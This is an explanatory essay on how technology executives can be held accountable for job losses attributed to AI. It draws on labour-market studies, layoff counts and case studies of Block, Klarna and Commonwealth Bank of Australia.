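# Accountability of technology executives for the labour effects of AI

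## What does it mean to hold an executive accountable for AI job losses?

The accountability of technology executives for the labour effects of artificial intelligence is a question in ethics, law and public policy. It concerns executives at two kinds of company. An AI developer, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, builds AI models and sells access to them. An AI deployer, such as a bank that uses AI to answer customers' letters, uses AI in its own operations, whether or not it built the AI. When a deployer uses AI for work that people used to do, some of those people may lose their jobs, and others may never be offered jobs they would otherwise have been offered. Both effects are called displacement.

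In February 2026 Block, the payments company that Jack Dorsey runs, announced that it would cut more than 4,000 of its roughly 10,000 staff (SiliconANGLE, *Block rallies after Dorsey slashes 40% of workforce in AI-native reset*, 2026). The company described the cut as a bet on AI. Critics blamed Dorsey personally, and others replied that he was doing his job. People dispute how many jobs AI has eliminated across the economy, but we can examine what critics accuse an executive like Dorsey of without knowing the total.

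### Cause, blame, liability and accountability

Much of the confusion comes from the word "responsible", which has many meanings. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart illustrated them in a 1968 story, quoted in the encyclopedia entry *Responsibility*, about a sea captain who loses his ship. The captain says that winter storms were responsible. A criminal court finds him responsible for negligence, a civil court finds him responsible for the lives and property lost, and he is morally responsible for the deaths. The legal philosopher Gardner later complained that writers still pick whichever sense suits their argument.

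Whether an executive caused a job loss is a separate question from whether the executive is morally responsible, legally liable or accountable for it. Executives are morally responsible if they deserve praise or blame for the loss, or have a duty to repair it, whatever the law says. They are legally liable if a court can order payment or punishment. They are accountable if they must explain the decision to someone who can judge it and impose consequences.

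Causing job losses does not necessarily make an executive blameworthy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* gives the example of someone who flips a switch and sets off an explosion that they had no reason to expect. They caused it, but it is doubtful that they deserve blame. The law can also penalise a company without penalising the people who run it. In *No one is personally accountable for AI. This must change*, Tsetis (2026) calls for personal legal consequences for AI executives who knowingly put the public at risk. Extending that proposal from public danger to layoffs would require a further argument.

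A hypothetical case shows the difference between causing a loss, deserving blame for it, being liable for it and being accountable for it. Calder runs a freight-billing company. In spring she buys scanning software to clear a backlog. A customer sees how well it works and buys it for its own office, and thirty clerks at an outside agency lose their work. Calder helped cause that loss, but she could not have foreseen it, broke no law and owes nobody an explanation. In summer a regional manager defies her written orders and dismisses eighty clerks without paying their final wages. If local law makes chief executives pay such wages themselves, whoever was at fault, Calder is liable, and no explanation would change what she owes. In autumn her board questions her about two hundred dismissals that her predecessor carried out, and it can remove her if it dislikes her answers. She is accountable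 for those dismissals, although she did not cause them, does not deserve blame for them and cannot be sued over them.

Moral responsibility is harder to isolate, since blaming someone for a loss normally presupposes that they played some part in it. Calder's closest case comes in winter, when she dismisses 150 clerks to look modern to other chief executives, knowing that the software cannot do their work. She caused this loss and deserves blame for it. But she is not liable, because she gives full notice and pays everything the law demands. She also now owns most of the voting shares, so no board can remove her against her will, and she is not accountable in any way that has real consequences for her.

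### The parts of accountability

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), by the public administration scholar Mark Bovens, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens was writing about European institutions, but his definition also applies well to companies.

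This rules out much of what is called accountability. A chief executive who publishes a long letter about layoffs has been transparent, but no specific person or body gets to question the letter. Consulting staff before a restructuring is also different from answering to them afterwards for the result. But the consequences can be informal. Bovens includes having to explain oneself in front of television cameras and the collapse of a public reputation.

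In *Structuring a “Dense Complexity”* (2005), the Yale law professor Jerry Mashaw divides the relationship more finely. He says any claim about accountability should specify who answers, to whom, about what, through what process, by what standard and with what effect. When a chief executive replaces a call centre with software, the answers depend on who is asking, and the same layoff can meet one body's standard and fail another's. A board asks whether the cut served the company, and can dismiss the chief executive. A court asks whether the company obeyed a statute, and can award damages. A committee of legislators can ask almost anything in public, but may have little to impose beyond embarrassment.

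Mashaw therefore thinks that the complaint about "unaccountable bureaucrats" is always false, since everyone answers to somebody for something. The same is true of executives, so a useful complaint would name what is missing, such as a forum in which the call-centre workers could question the decision.

Mashaw believes markets count as a forum, because customers, lenders and workers discipline a firm when they take their business, money or labour elsewhere. He quotes the political scientist Richard Mulgan, who calls this a misuse of the concept because accountability requires someone with authority to call the actor to account. On Bovens's definition Mulgan has the better case, at least for share prices, since a person who sells shares asks the chief executive no questions and hears no reasons. Investors may also reward conduct that displaced workers object to. Block's shares rose more than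 23 percent in late trading after it announced the cuts. According to SiliconANGLE, Block had that day beaten analysts' earnings forecasts by one cent a share and missed their revenue forecast. The cuts are therefore the likelier reason for the rise, though nobody can separate the effects cleanly.

*An Interactionist View of Accountability*, a study of democratic government, gives two grounds on which people may claim the right to act as a forum: they delegated power to the actor, or the actor's decisions affect them. In a company, shareholders can appeal to delegation, since the managers run the business with their money. Displaced workers can appeal to being affected, and their claim is stronger if they had no say in the decision. But unlike shareholders, they have to show that the decision made them worse off, and with AI the cause of any one job loss can be hard to establish.

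A forum with formal powers may also lack the will or the means to use them, in which case *An Interactionist View of Accountability* calls it a paper tiger. Block's (2026) proxy statement names Dorsey as both head of the company and chair of its board. He therefore leads the board that would question him, but this does not make it a paper tiger, because the other directors still have votes.

### The chain of decisions

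Several parties usually contribute to a job loss caused by AI. The developer builds a model, sets its price and tells customers what it can do. The deployer's chief executive decides whether to use it, and whether to put the time it saves into more output, shorter hours or a smaller payroll. In public, companies tend to emphasise growth, but The Irish Times' *How will history judge today’s chief executives?* (2026) quotes one unnamed top executive who admitted that the real purpose was productivity and "to lose jobs". The board appoints the chief executive, sets their pay and can block a large restructuring. Investors elect the board and move the share price. Governments write the rules on dismissal and notice, and decide how much support unemployed people get.

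The links can overlap. Block built its own AI tool, Goose, according to Bloomberg's *Jack Dorsey’s Block Slashes Nearly Half Its Staff in AI Bet* (2026), so it supplied some of the technology it deployed. Bloomberg also noted that Block had been restructuring since 2024 while its stock lagged, so investors may have played a part well before the announcement.

With so many participants, each can blame another. Bovens discusses this as "the problem of many hands" and describes four ways for a forum to deal with it. The forum can hold the organisation to account as a single body, hold the person at the top to account for everything, or make any member answer for the whole, which would be grossly unfair to someone like a payroll clerk. It can also judge each individual by their own contribution, which Bovens considers morally the most adequate approach.

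Outsiders seldom know enough about who did what to judge individual contributions. Block's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), its filing with the US securities regulator, gives the size of the cut, more than 40 percent of the workforce, and the expected cost, $450 million to $500 million. It attributes the decision to "the Company" and not to any individual, mentions no board vote, and is signed by the chief legal officer. Anyone who wants a person to question is left with the chief executive. This is only roughly fair, but a chief executive who expects to answer for everything has a reason to find out what the managers below are doing.

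Inside a large company, the decision to cut jobs typically starts with the chief executive and the finance chief, who set a target in money or headcount. The board approves it or at least hears about it. Division heads choose which teams will shrink, and human-resources staff and lawyers turn that into a list of names and check the notice rules. *Why IT leaders need to be involved in layoff decision-making* (McEachran, 2026) reported that companies often overlook the people closest to where AI is in use when making these decisions, though those people are better placed to judge what it can automate. A chief executive may be excused for not knowing that the software would fail, but the excuse is much weaker if they never asked the people who knew.

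### Displacement without dismissal

An employer can also cut jobs without laying anyone off. It can shrink by attrition, leaving posts empty when people resign or retire, or it can impose a hiring freeze. If a department starts with 200 people, 15 percent of its staff leave every year and nobody is replaced, it has 170 people after one year, about 145 after two and about 123 after three, a loss of about 77 jobs.

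These methods hurt different people. A layoff places the loss on workers already in a job, while restricting recruitment can protect those workers at the expense of outsiders, who are often young (Meng and Chen, 2026, *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*). Some evidence suggests that employers adopting AI favour the quieter methods over layoffs. *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2025) uses the résumés of 65 million US workers at more than 280,000 firms, and identifies firms adopting generative AI by their advertisements for staff to integrate it. Junior employment fell in those firms relative to the others, mostly because adopters hired more slowly, while senior employment hardly changed.

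Sweden shows how a government can influence the choice. Employers there generally have to dismiss the newest staff first. ProMarket, an economics publication at the University of Chicago, reported that Swedish employers with high exposure to AI were leaving vacancies unfilled and hiring fewer newcomers rather than laying off juniors in large numbers.

None of this shows that AI caused the wider decline in young people's employment. Using US data from 21 states, Meng and Chen compared workers aged 22 to 24 with workers aged 35 to 44, and industries highly exposed to AI with the rest. Relative to both comparison groups, young workers' employment in the exposed industries fell by about 16 percent between 2021–22 and the end of 2025. It fell by about 15 and 18 percent on the same measure around the recessions of 2001 and 2008–09, long before generative AI. In those recessions, however, older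 workers in the exposed industries also lost ground, whereas recently they seem to have held steady. Meng and Chen conclude that it is impossible to tell from public data which method employers used, or whether AI was the reason.

It is harder to hold an executive accountable for a hiring freeze than for layoffs. A dismissed clerk has a date, a letter and sometimes a legal claim, while a graduate whom the company would have hired in a normal year has none of these and probably does not know that there is anything to complain about. US law requires larger employers to give advance notice of a mass layoff, known as a WARN notice, but not of a hiring freeze. A freeze therefore suits an executive who wants to avoid questions, but it also suits one who wants to spare the current staff, and it is hard to tell from outside which motive is at work.

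### Two starting positions

In a second essay, *Accountability and Institutional Design*, Mashaw remarks that much of the dispute about accountability is about what particular institutions are meant to do. This is true of AI job losses, where people disagree about what a company is for before they disagree about any particular layoff.

Some people argue that executives do what markets require. In *Stop blaming CEOs for AI job cuts*, published in Calgary's Business, the columnist Nick Kossovan argues that a chief executive's job is to protect the company's future, not to protect jobs. If three people with AI can produce what ten produced without it, a company that keeps all ten will fall behind one that does not. On this view, Dorsey did what shareholders hired him to do, and workers are responsible for adapting.

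The other camp holds that executives choose to cut jobs and should answer for that choice. Competition may push a company to adopt AI without forcing it to use the gains to cut staff. In Techdirt's *CEOs Who Think AI Replaces Their Employees Are Just Bad CEOs* (2026), Mike Masnick, who considers the tools powerful, argues that many chief executives choose badly. He says they build a working prototype with an AI tool and conclude that they need fewer people, having never seen the security checks and legal review needed to turn a prototype into a product. The headline finding of Fortune's *90% of executives say AI hasn't boosted productivity* (2026) supports this camp, since some of those companies are cutting jobs anyway. Their executives cannot claim that AI has already made the dismissed workers' jobs unnecessary. They can still say that they are cutting jobs because they expect gains later,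 but they are then responsible for choosing to bet on those gains.

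## How many job cuts has AI caused, and how can anyone tell?

Before blaming an executive for replacing workers with AI, critics need to establish that AI caused the job losses. Executives often say it did, and the most widely quoted figure comes from their statements. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a Chicago firm that employers hire to help dismissed staff find new work, counts the job cuts that US employers announce each month and sorts them by the reasons employers give. Employers cited AI for 142,393 cuts from January to November 2026, about 21 percent of the total, according to Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026). They cited it for 54,694 in the same months of 2025.

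### What the Challenger figures measure

Challenger does not verify the reasons it records. AI's share has also grown partly because the total has shrunk. Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*, put all announced cuts for the eleven months at 692,510, down 41 percent from 1,170,821 a year earlier, while AI's share rose from under 5 percent to about 21 percent. But the 2025 total included 293,753 cuts that Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report* (2025) attributed to the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's drive to shrink the federal government. Without those unusual cuts, AI's share in 2025 would have been about 6 percent, so it has still more than tripled.

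The monthly figures vary widely. Employers cited AI for 1,265 cuts in October 2026 and 20,992 in November. Procter & Gamble probably accounts for much of the difference. The Ohio-based company said in November that it would shrink its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30 percent by 2030, and named AI among the reasons. Announced cuts in Ohio came to 15,790 that month, up from 1,380 a year earlier. If Procter & Gamble accounts for most of these, one month's figure includes cuts planned over about four years. Some of those cuts may never happen, and AI is only one of the company's reasons for them.

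The count also misses a lot. An employer that stops filling vacancies has no layoff to announce, and one that replaces people with software can give a different reason or none. (New York's disclosure record makes it possible to check whether employers give the same reason on an official form as in a press release.) So the true number could be higher or lower than 142,393.

Challenger's figure works out at about 12,900 job cuts a month. *Gen Z is losing the most in the AI economy* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported an estimate by Goldman Sachs economists that AI was eliminating about 11,000 US jobs a month, down from 16,000 two months earlier. Goldman's number is a net estimate and Challenger's is a gross count of announcements, so their similarity does not confirm either.

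Total employment is also a poor check on employers' claims about AI job cuts. The United States has roughly 160 million jobs, and the 142,393 cuts in Challenger's count are less than a tenth of one percent of them, so the national figures would look much the same even if every employer in the count were telling the truth. Scripps News' *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) reported that unemployment fell to 4 percent that month, even though employers cut more jobs than they added. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) compared an earlier running total with labour data of this kind and concluded that the data did not support employers' claims, which goes too far.

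### Evidence from payrolls

Economists can avoid relying on employers' explanations by comparing occupations that are highly exposed to AI, meaning that a language model could do many of their tasks, with less exposed ones. The largest such study, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), uses data from the payroll company ADP. Its latest edition follows between 3.5 and 5 million US workers a month through June 2026. The researchers ranked occupations by exposure and divided them into five groups.

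They found no sign of widespread displacement. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment in the sample grew by about 6 percent overall and by about 4 percent in the most exposed fifth of occupations. The sample contains only firms that survived the whole period, which probably inflates both numbers.

Young workers did much worse. Among people aged 22 to 25, employment has fallen by about 11 percent since November 2022 in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grown by about 10 percent in the other three. For every 100 young workers they each had then, the exposed occupations now have about 89 and the less exposed ones about 110. Since 89 is 19 percent less than 110, Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe employment of young workers in exposed jobs as 19 percent below where it would be had it kept pace with that in less exposed jobs. More experienced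 workers show no comparable gap.

Almost none of this came from layoffs. The rate at which young workers left or lost their jobs fell after 2022, at least as much in the most exposed occupations as in the least exposed. Instead, a gap opened in hiring. The payroll study is therefore a poor check on Challenger's figures, because Challenger counts announced cuts, while the study mostly found people whom employers never hired. Irwin and Brown (2026) likewise suggest in *1m+ missing jobs* that AI's effects may be appearing as slower hiring rather than rising unemployment.

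Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive, and their own checks show why it is unclear whether AI caused the gap. Without any adjustment, young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by about 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. Adjusting for the share of workers in each occupation who have college degrees halves the gap to about 9 points. Adjusting for interest rates and remote work as well reduces it to 8 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The data can't distinguish between two explanations. Something other than AI may have gone wrong for young graduates, or AI may be especially good at the written, standardised knowledge that colleges teach, in which case adjusting for education removes part of the effect that the researchers want to measure.

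There are other reasons for doubt. Exposed and less exposed occupations were already diverging at times before ChatGPT, particularly during the pandemic, and the gap is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys. Meng and Chen also found that young workers in exposed industries fell behind by about as much around two earlier recessions. However, the gap widened from 15 percent in July 2025 to 19 percent in June 2026, long after interest rates peaked. The losses also cluster in occupations where people use Anthropic's model Claude to do tasks outright, while employment has held steady or grown where people mostly use it to help them with their work. It is hard to see why interest rates would produce that pattern. The researchers' own summary, *No Widespread Displacement* (2026), says that the question cannot yet be answered definitively. That seems right, though I read the pattern of automation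 as real evidence that AI has played some part.

*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) used a government household survey and found no spike in recent graduates' unemployment in June, July and August 2026 compared with earlier summers. Their unemployment also did not rise significantly relative to older graduates or to young people without degrees. Counting people who want a job but have stopped looking did not change the result. AI may still have reduced graduate employment in exposed occupations, because a graduate who fails to get a job as a programmer and takes one in a restaurant is not unemployed. The Yale Budget Lab, a policy research centre that tracks AI and employment, also found no clear link between the two in its analysis of 14 October, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear*.

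### Evidence from firms

In studies of exposed occupations, two firms that employ the same kinds of people count as equally exposed, even if only one of them has bought any AI. Kharazian, Simon and Stevens (2026) avoid this problem in *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs* by looking at what firms spend on AI. They work for Ramp, which handles companies' card and bill payments, and Revelio Labs, which builds workforce records from online professional profiles. They linked the two companies' data to follow AI spending and headcount at 21,559 US firms.

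The researchers counted a firm as an adopter once it had spent at least $100 a month on AI for three consecutive months, and grouped adopters by spending per employee. Firms that never adopt AI tend to be growing more slowly already, so the researchers compared adopters with firms in the same spending group that had not adopted yet but later would. Over the two years after adoption, headcount at the heaviest-spending third of adopters was 10.2 percent higher than at the comparison firms, and entry-level headcount was 12 percent higher. Headcount did not change significantly at the lighter spenders.

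This is evidence against the view that adopting AI generally means cutting staff, but I don't think we can infer much from it about the companies that make the news. The heavy spenders had 27 employees on average and were already growing quickly. The researchers checked the comparison using 11 months before adoption, and in 3 of them the two sets of firms had already diverged. A start-up that has just raised money may use it to buy AI and hire people, without either causing the other. Hosseini and Lichtinger, who identified adopters by their job advertisements, found that junior employment fell at those firms, so the result may depend heavily on which adopters a researcher looks at.

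Researchers can also ask executives in private. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026, with the help of central banks. More than 90 percent said that AI had made no difference to employment at their firm over the past three years. In the United States, 89 percent said so, and the average estimated effect there was a 0.09 percent reduction in employment.

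Employers still supplied these answers themselves, but an executive filling in a central bank's questionnaire has less reason to impress investors than one announcing a restructuring. That makes the survey a useful contrast with Challenger's figures. The two are also compatible, because the ninety percent is a share of firms, not workers. A few very large employers could announce tens of thousands of cuts while almost everyone else truthfully reported none. The survey is also nearly a year old and closed before most of the cuts that Challenger counted in 2026.

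### AI washing and its rivals

AI washing means blaming AI for job cuts that have other causes. It lets executives tell shareholders the good news that AI has made the company more efficient, instead of admitting that the company hired too many people, which may well have been their own mistake. But employers don't always blame AI. In November 2026 they attributed 25,107 cuts to market and economic conditions, more than they attributed to AI, according to Human Resources Director.

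SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research, accepts that automation may have caused some narrow layoffs, but attributes others to companies reducing headcount after hiring too many people during the pandemic, or freeing up cash to invest in AI. Outsiders can look for signs of over-hiring. If a company doubled its sales team in 2021 and is now cutting mainly from that team, while departments that use AI more heavily keep their staff, AI is probably not the main reason.

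Higher interest rates may also explain some job cuts, since borrowing became much more expensive in 2022 and 2023 and companies that had expanded on cheap loans had to economise. This explanation has become less convincing over time. It also explains little of the gap among young workers, which hardly changes when Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjust only for occupations' exposure to interest rates. Higher rates could still explain cuts at a particular company with large debts.

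A company may also cut staff to pay for AI. If it dismisses 500 people so that it can spend their salaries on computing power, its executive can truthfully say that AI caused the cuts. But this is not displacement, because no machine does the work those people did, and an executive who lets the public think otherwise is misleading them. The executive should have to defend the decision to spend the money on computing power instead of salaries.

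A simple way to test a company's claim about AI is to ask which tasks the AI has taken over. Challenger and the labour-data company Lightcast both say that an employer's plan must name the work that AI changes, Human Resources Director reported. A journalist or former employee could contradict an insurer that says its software now reads and sorts incoming claims, but not one that says only that it is "reorganising around AI". Nobody has a good estimate of how common AI washing is, and weak national effects on jobs do not show that any one company is lying.

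### Cuts made in advance

Some executives cut jobs because they think AI will soon be able to do the work. In January 2026 Thomas Davenport and Laks Srinivasan reported in the Harvard Business Review, based on a survey of executives, that companies were laying people off because of AI's potential, not its performance. This isn't AI washing if the executive sincerely believes the forecast. But the worker then loses a job because of a belief about AI, even if that belief turns out to be false.

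The executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues reported almost no effect from AI so far, but they expected it to reduce employment at their firms by 0.7 percent on average over the next three years. US executives expected a reduction of 1.2 percent. The researchers estimate that the overall reduction would mean about 1.75 million fewer jobs across the four countries by 2028. British executives expected about two-thirds of their reduction to come from hiring fewer people. US employees who answered the same questions, however, expected AI to raise employment at their firms by 0.5 percent.

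Of the same executives, 89 percent reported no effect on productivity, which fits the finding Fortune reported. But *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026), a survey of nearly 750 corporate executives, found productivity gains that varied by sector. Some companies may therefore have cut staff because AI was already doing the work.

Executives who cut jobs in anticipation of AI have a case. AI use is spreading quickly. In Britain, the share of firms using it rose from 61 percent to 71 percent in less than a year, and the employment reduction that British executives expected grew from 0.8 percent to 1.4 percent. The executives in these surveys have also been good at predicting their own firms' sales and employment a year ahead, and a company that waits for proof may have to make deeper cuts later. But predicting next year's sales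 is different from predicting what a new technology will do over three years. An executive can often test the forecast cheaply by running the software alongside the staff for a few months, and can reduce numbers through attrition while waiting for the results. An executive who could have done this but went straight to dismissals is hard to defend.

### Working out the answer for one firm

Suppose Tolland, an invented insurer, cuts 1,000 jobs and says AI is the reason. Challenger would count all 1,000 as AI cuts. To find out how many AI caused, we need to ask how many of those jobs Tolland would have cut if it had not used or invested in AI. This is the counterfactual test. Imagine the company's internal records show the following breakdown.

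| Why Tolland cut the jobs | Jobs | Does software do the work? | Would the jobs have gone without AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| It hired too many people during the pandemic | 300 | No | Yes |
| It wanted cash for AI contracts | 250 | No | No |
| Software took over routine claims | 200 | Yes | 80 would, 120 would not |
| It expects software to take over next year | 250 | Not yet | No |

Tolland had 800 claims handlers in the offices that received the software, and it cut 200 of them, or 25 percent. Over the same months, it cut 10 percent of the handlers in similar offices that were still waiting for the software, because customers were making fewer claims. If Tolland would also have cut 10 percent in the first set of offices without the software, then 80 of the 200 jobs would have been lost anyway, and the software accounts for the other 120. Kharazian and colleagues rely on the same kind of comparison.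 The comparison fails if the offices already differed before the software arrived, for example if Tolland installed it first in offices that it already planned to shrink.

AI has displaced 120 people at Tolland so far. The count rises to 370 if it includes the jobs that the company expects software to take over, and to 620 if it includes everyone who would still have a job had Tolland ignored AI. Each is a defensible count of the jobs lost to AI, and all three are well below 1,000.

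The figure of 620 assumes that Tolland's business would have carried on as normal without AI. But its competitors would still have had AI, and they might have cut their prices and taken some of Tolland's customers. If Tolland would have lost 150 other jobs as a result, its decision to use AI reduced employment by 470 on balance. This is the better comparison for judging Tolland's chief executive, because she controlled her own company's use of AI but not whether AI existed. However, it is much more speculative, and an executive has an interest in making the estimate of 150 as large as possible.

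### How much certainty accountability needs

Outsiders will rarely have records like Tolland's, so they have to judge executives under uncertainty. How much uncertainty is acceptable depends on what they want to do.

Tolland's chief executive said publicly that AI was the reason for 1,000 job cuts, and she has the records that would show whether this is true. A board, a legislator or a union should therefore be able to ask her for a breakdown of the cuts without first having to prove what caused them.

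Blaming her requires more, and what it requires depends on the accusation. A critic who blames her for displacing the claims handlers needs good reason to think that the software caused their job losses. The cause of the 250 job cuts made in advance is not really in dispute, since she acted on a forecast, so the critic needs to show that the forecast was careless. A critic who accuses her of AI washing is accusing her of dishonesty and needs evidence about what she knew, such as a budget that included the same cuts and was drawn up before the company had considered AI.

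In an ordinary civil case in the United States or England, the claimant generally has to show that the claim is more likely true than not. If a law compensated workers displaced by AI, a handler from one of the offices with the software could point out that AI had caused 120 of the 200 lost jobs, or 60 percent. That might be enough, although if all 200 workers made the same claim, 80 would be wrong and nobody could tell which. A worker picked at random from all 1,000 would have only a 12 percent chance of having lost their job to software that was already doing the work. Many legal duties do not depend on why jobs were cut. For example, an employer that owes its staff notice of a mass layoff owes it whether or not AI was the reason.

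Governments can act on even weaker evidence. A programme to help young people into work could reasonably rely on the 19 percent gap that Brynjolfsson and colleagues found, even if AI turns out to have caused only half of it, since those young people need work whatever the cause. But the gap could not justify penalising a particular executive, because it does not show which companies would otherwise have hired these young people.

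## What have executives said and done about AI job cuts, and what followed?

Block has one of the fullest public records among companies that have blamed AI for job cuts. Dorsey explained the cuts to his staff, shareholders and a podcast audience, and Block has since published three sets of quarterly results.

### How Block decided

Block was cutting jobs long before Dorsey gave AI as the reason. According to Baller Alert's *Block Layoffs Continue as Jack Dorsey Cuts Jobs Again*, it employed 13,000 people in late 2023, when he wrote that the company had grown much faster than its business. Block cut about 1,000 jobs in January 2024 and another 931 in March 2025. Benzinga reported that Dorsey told staff at the time of the March 2025 cuts that Block was not replacing people with AI.

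In early February 2026, Block was preparing another cut that put up to 10 percent of its staff at risk, according to *Dorsey’s Block cutting up to 10% of staff in efficiency push* (Mascarenhas and Mason, 2026). Nineteen days later, Dorsey announced a cut of more than 40 percent.

Dorsey described his reasoning on a podcast run by the venture capital firm Sequoia (summarised in Burleigh, 2026, *Twitter cofounder Jack Dorsey breaks down his thought process*). He and other leaders tried new AI models over the December holidays and decided that Block could be much smaller. They asked how few people it would take to keep the service running and satisfy regulators, and then how few it would take to rebuild the company around AI and still meet the growth targets they had given investors. They left some margin for mistakes, and Dorsey admits they made some. The decision took about three weeks.

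Those questions produce a minimum headcount but do not identify the tasks that AI had taken over. A chief executive who simply suspected the company was overstaffed could have asked nearly all of them without any AI.

Dorsey set out the plan for the board in a detailed note, and the directors were receptive. As lead independent director, Roelof Botha was the obvious person to challenge it, but he has also co-written a note with Dorsey on how AI should change the way companies are organised. He may have agreed with the plan for good reasons, but an outsider would not expect him to be sceptical of it.

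### What Dorsey told staff and shareholders

Dorsey posted his note to staff on X. He wrote that Block would keep just under 6,000 people and that everyone would find out that day whether they were staying. He apologised to those who were leaving. They would get 20 weeks' salary plus a week for each year of service, six months of health care, shares vesting through the end of May, their work devices and $5,000. Staff outside the United States would get similar support, adjusted to local requirements.

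He also wrote that Block was not in trouble. Block's *Q4 2025 Shareholder Letter* supports this, reporting that quarterly gross profit (revenue minus the direct cost of the services sold) had grown 24 percent in a year to $2.87 billion. But shareholders had done badly. According to Block's proxy statement, $100 invested in the company at the end of 2020 was worth about $30 five years later, while the same sum in an index of North American technology shares had grown to about $229. He may therefore have felt pressure to do something dramatic for investors even though the company was profitable.

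Dorsey argued for one large cut on the grounds that repeated rounds damage morale and trust. He later said that acting before Block was in serious difficulty allowed it to be more generous to the people leaving. This is a good argument if the cuts were coming anyway and the company stops after the first round.

The dispute about over-hiring began almost at once. In a follow-up post, Dorsey conceded that Block had hired too many people during the pandemic because he had wrongly built separate organisations for its two main businesses, Square and Cash App. He said Block had corrected this in mid-2024 (Fox Business, *Jack Dorsey cuts nearly half of Block workforce amid major AI overhaul*). In *Block CEO Jack Dorsey lays off nearly half of his staff*, Angelo (2026) nevertheless took the post as an admission that over-hiring was part of the reason for the cut.

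The New York State Common Retirement Fund (2026), a Block shareholder, also quoted Dorsey's admission in a letter to other investors. It suggested that the cuts bordered on AI washing, but left out his claim to have already fixed the problem. The fund's point about Block's spending was stronger. Five months before the layoffs, Block held a three-day staff festival that added $68.1 million to its expenses, roughly what it pays 200 employees in a year.

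The fund wanted the board to set up a technology committee that could check whether the "AI transformation" was genuine. The board opposed the proposal. Block's directors and executive officers together held 53.3 percent of the votes, so the proposal could not pass unless some of them supported it.

Block's finance chief, Amrita Ahuja, denied that the cut was about "bloat". Fortune (2026) reported that gross profit per employee would double to about $2 million in 2026 if Block met its targets. Most of that increase would come from having fewer employees. If Block had kept 10,000 people and still made the $12.2 billion of gross profit it forecast, gross profit per employee would have been about $1.2 million.

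### What happened at Block afterwards

Within weeks, Block had rehired about four people in engineering, recruiting and other departments, according to Business Today's *Jack Dorsey-led Block rehires a few laid-off employees* (2026). That is a small number out of more than 4,000, and it gives little support to critics who want to argue that Block immediately regretted the cut. One of those rehired said that Block had blamed the layoff on a clerical error. It is alarming that a company could dismiss someone by clerical error, and it suggests that three weeks was not long enough.

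There is much less information about the workers. Fortune (2026) described one who had joined Block to build AI tools and lost the job weeks later. In November, Tech Times UK's *Laid-Off Block Worker Compares Job Hunt to Dating Apps* (2026) reported on another, whose job search had brought promising interviews, silence and rejection. Two stories cannot show how 4,000 people have fared, and Block has no obvious reason to find out.

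Block's *Form 8-K* (2026) for the first quarter shows an operating loss of $172 million but a record $728 million in adjusted operating income, the measure the company prefers. Dorsey told shareholders that each engineer was making more than 2.5 times as many changes to Block's live software as in January. This is weak evidence of productivity, because it counts changes regardless of their value, and the average per engineer rises automatically if a company dismisses those who make the fewest.

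Block's adjusted operating income was $923 million in the third quarter, up $443 million, or 92 percent, on a year earlier. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Block (XYZ) Q3 2026* (2026) attributed the rise almost entirely to Cash App's lending business, but the layoffs probably contributed more than that suggests. Block expects them to save $800 million to $900 million a year. If the savings arrive evenly, they come to a little over $200 million a quarter, about half of the increase. By September the restructuring had cost $495 million, equal to about seven months of the expected savings.

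These results support Dorsey's claim that Block could run with far fewer people. They don't show that AI made that possible, since an overstaffed company would also become more profitable after a large layoff.

He told shareholders in February that most companies would make similar changes within a year, but with under three months left, there is little sign of this. US employers have announced about a fifth fewer job cuts this year than last, even leaving out the federal government's cuts in 2025.

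On 4 November, one day after raising its profit forecast, Block began cutting jobs again, in customer operations, risk operations and the teams that produce learning material. Dorsey had said he wanted to avoid a second round of cuts. Baller Alert, an entertainment site relaying Business Insider's reporting, said Block had not disclosed the number of jobs cut.

The new severance terms set a minimum of seven weeks' pay, down from 20 in February, but US employees who sign a separation agreement can also receive 90 days' pay without working. For someone with four years' service, the total is about 24 weeks, the same as in February. Health cover fell from six months to three, and much of the pay now depends on signing the agreement.

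SmartArena's *Block* (2026) reported that the shares rose 15.3 percent that day, to $87.63. The rise followed strong results, so it doesn't show what investors thought of the new layoffs.

### Two companies that changed course

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, promoted AI as a replacement for workers more than most companies did. In February 2024 it announced that an assistant built with OpenAI had handled two-thirds of customer-service chats in its first month, doing the work of 700 full-time agents. Most of Klarna's agents worked for outside contractors, so the company could use fewer of them without dismissing anyone itself. It also stopped most hiring and let its own workforce shrink as people left.

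In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had put too much weight on cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna started recruiting human agents again so that customers could always reach a person.

Klarna added people for some conversations, while its AI assistant took on more work overall. In November 2025 the company put the assistant's work at the equivalent of 853 agents, more than at the start. Critics of AI layoffs therefore overstate the case when they cite Klarna as proof that the automation failed, as they often do. The new agents worked remotely and on flexible terms, so Klarna was not giving anyone their old job back. Siemiatkowski's admission did him little visible harm, and four months later he took Klarna public at a valuation of about $15 billion.

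In July 2025 Commonwealth Bank of Australia said it would cut 45 customer-service jobs after introducing a voice bot to answer calls, a decision it later reversed completely. The bank claimed the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union said calls were rising, and that the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones. The union took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal.

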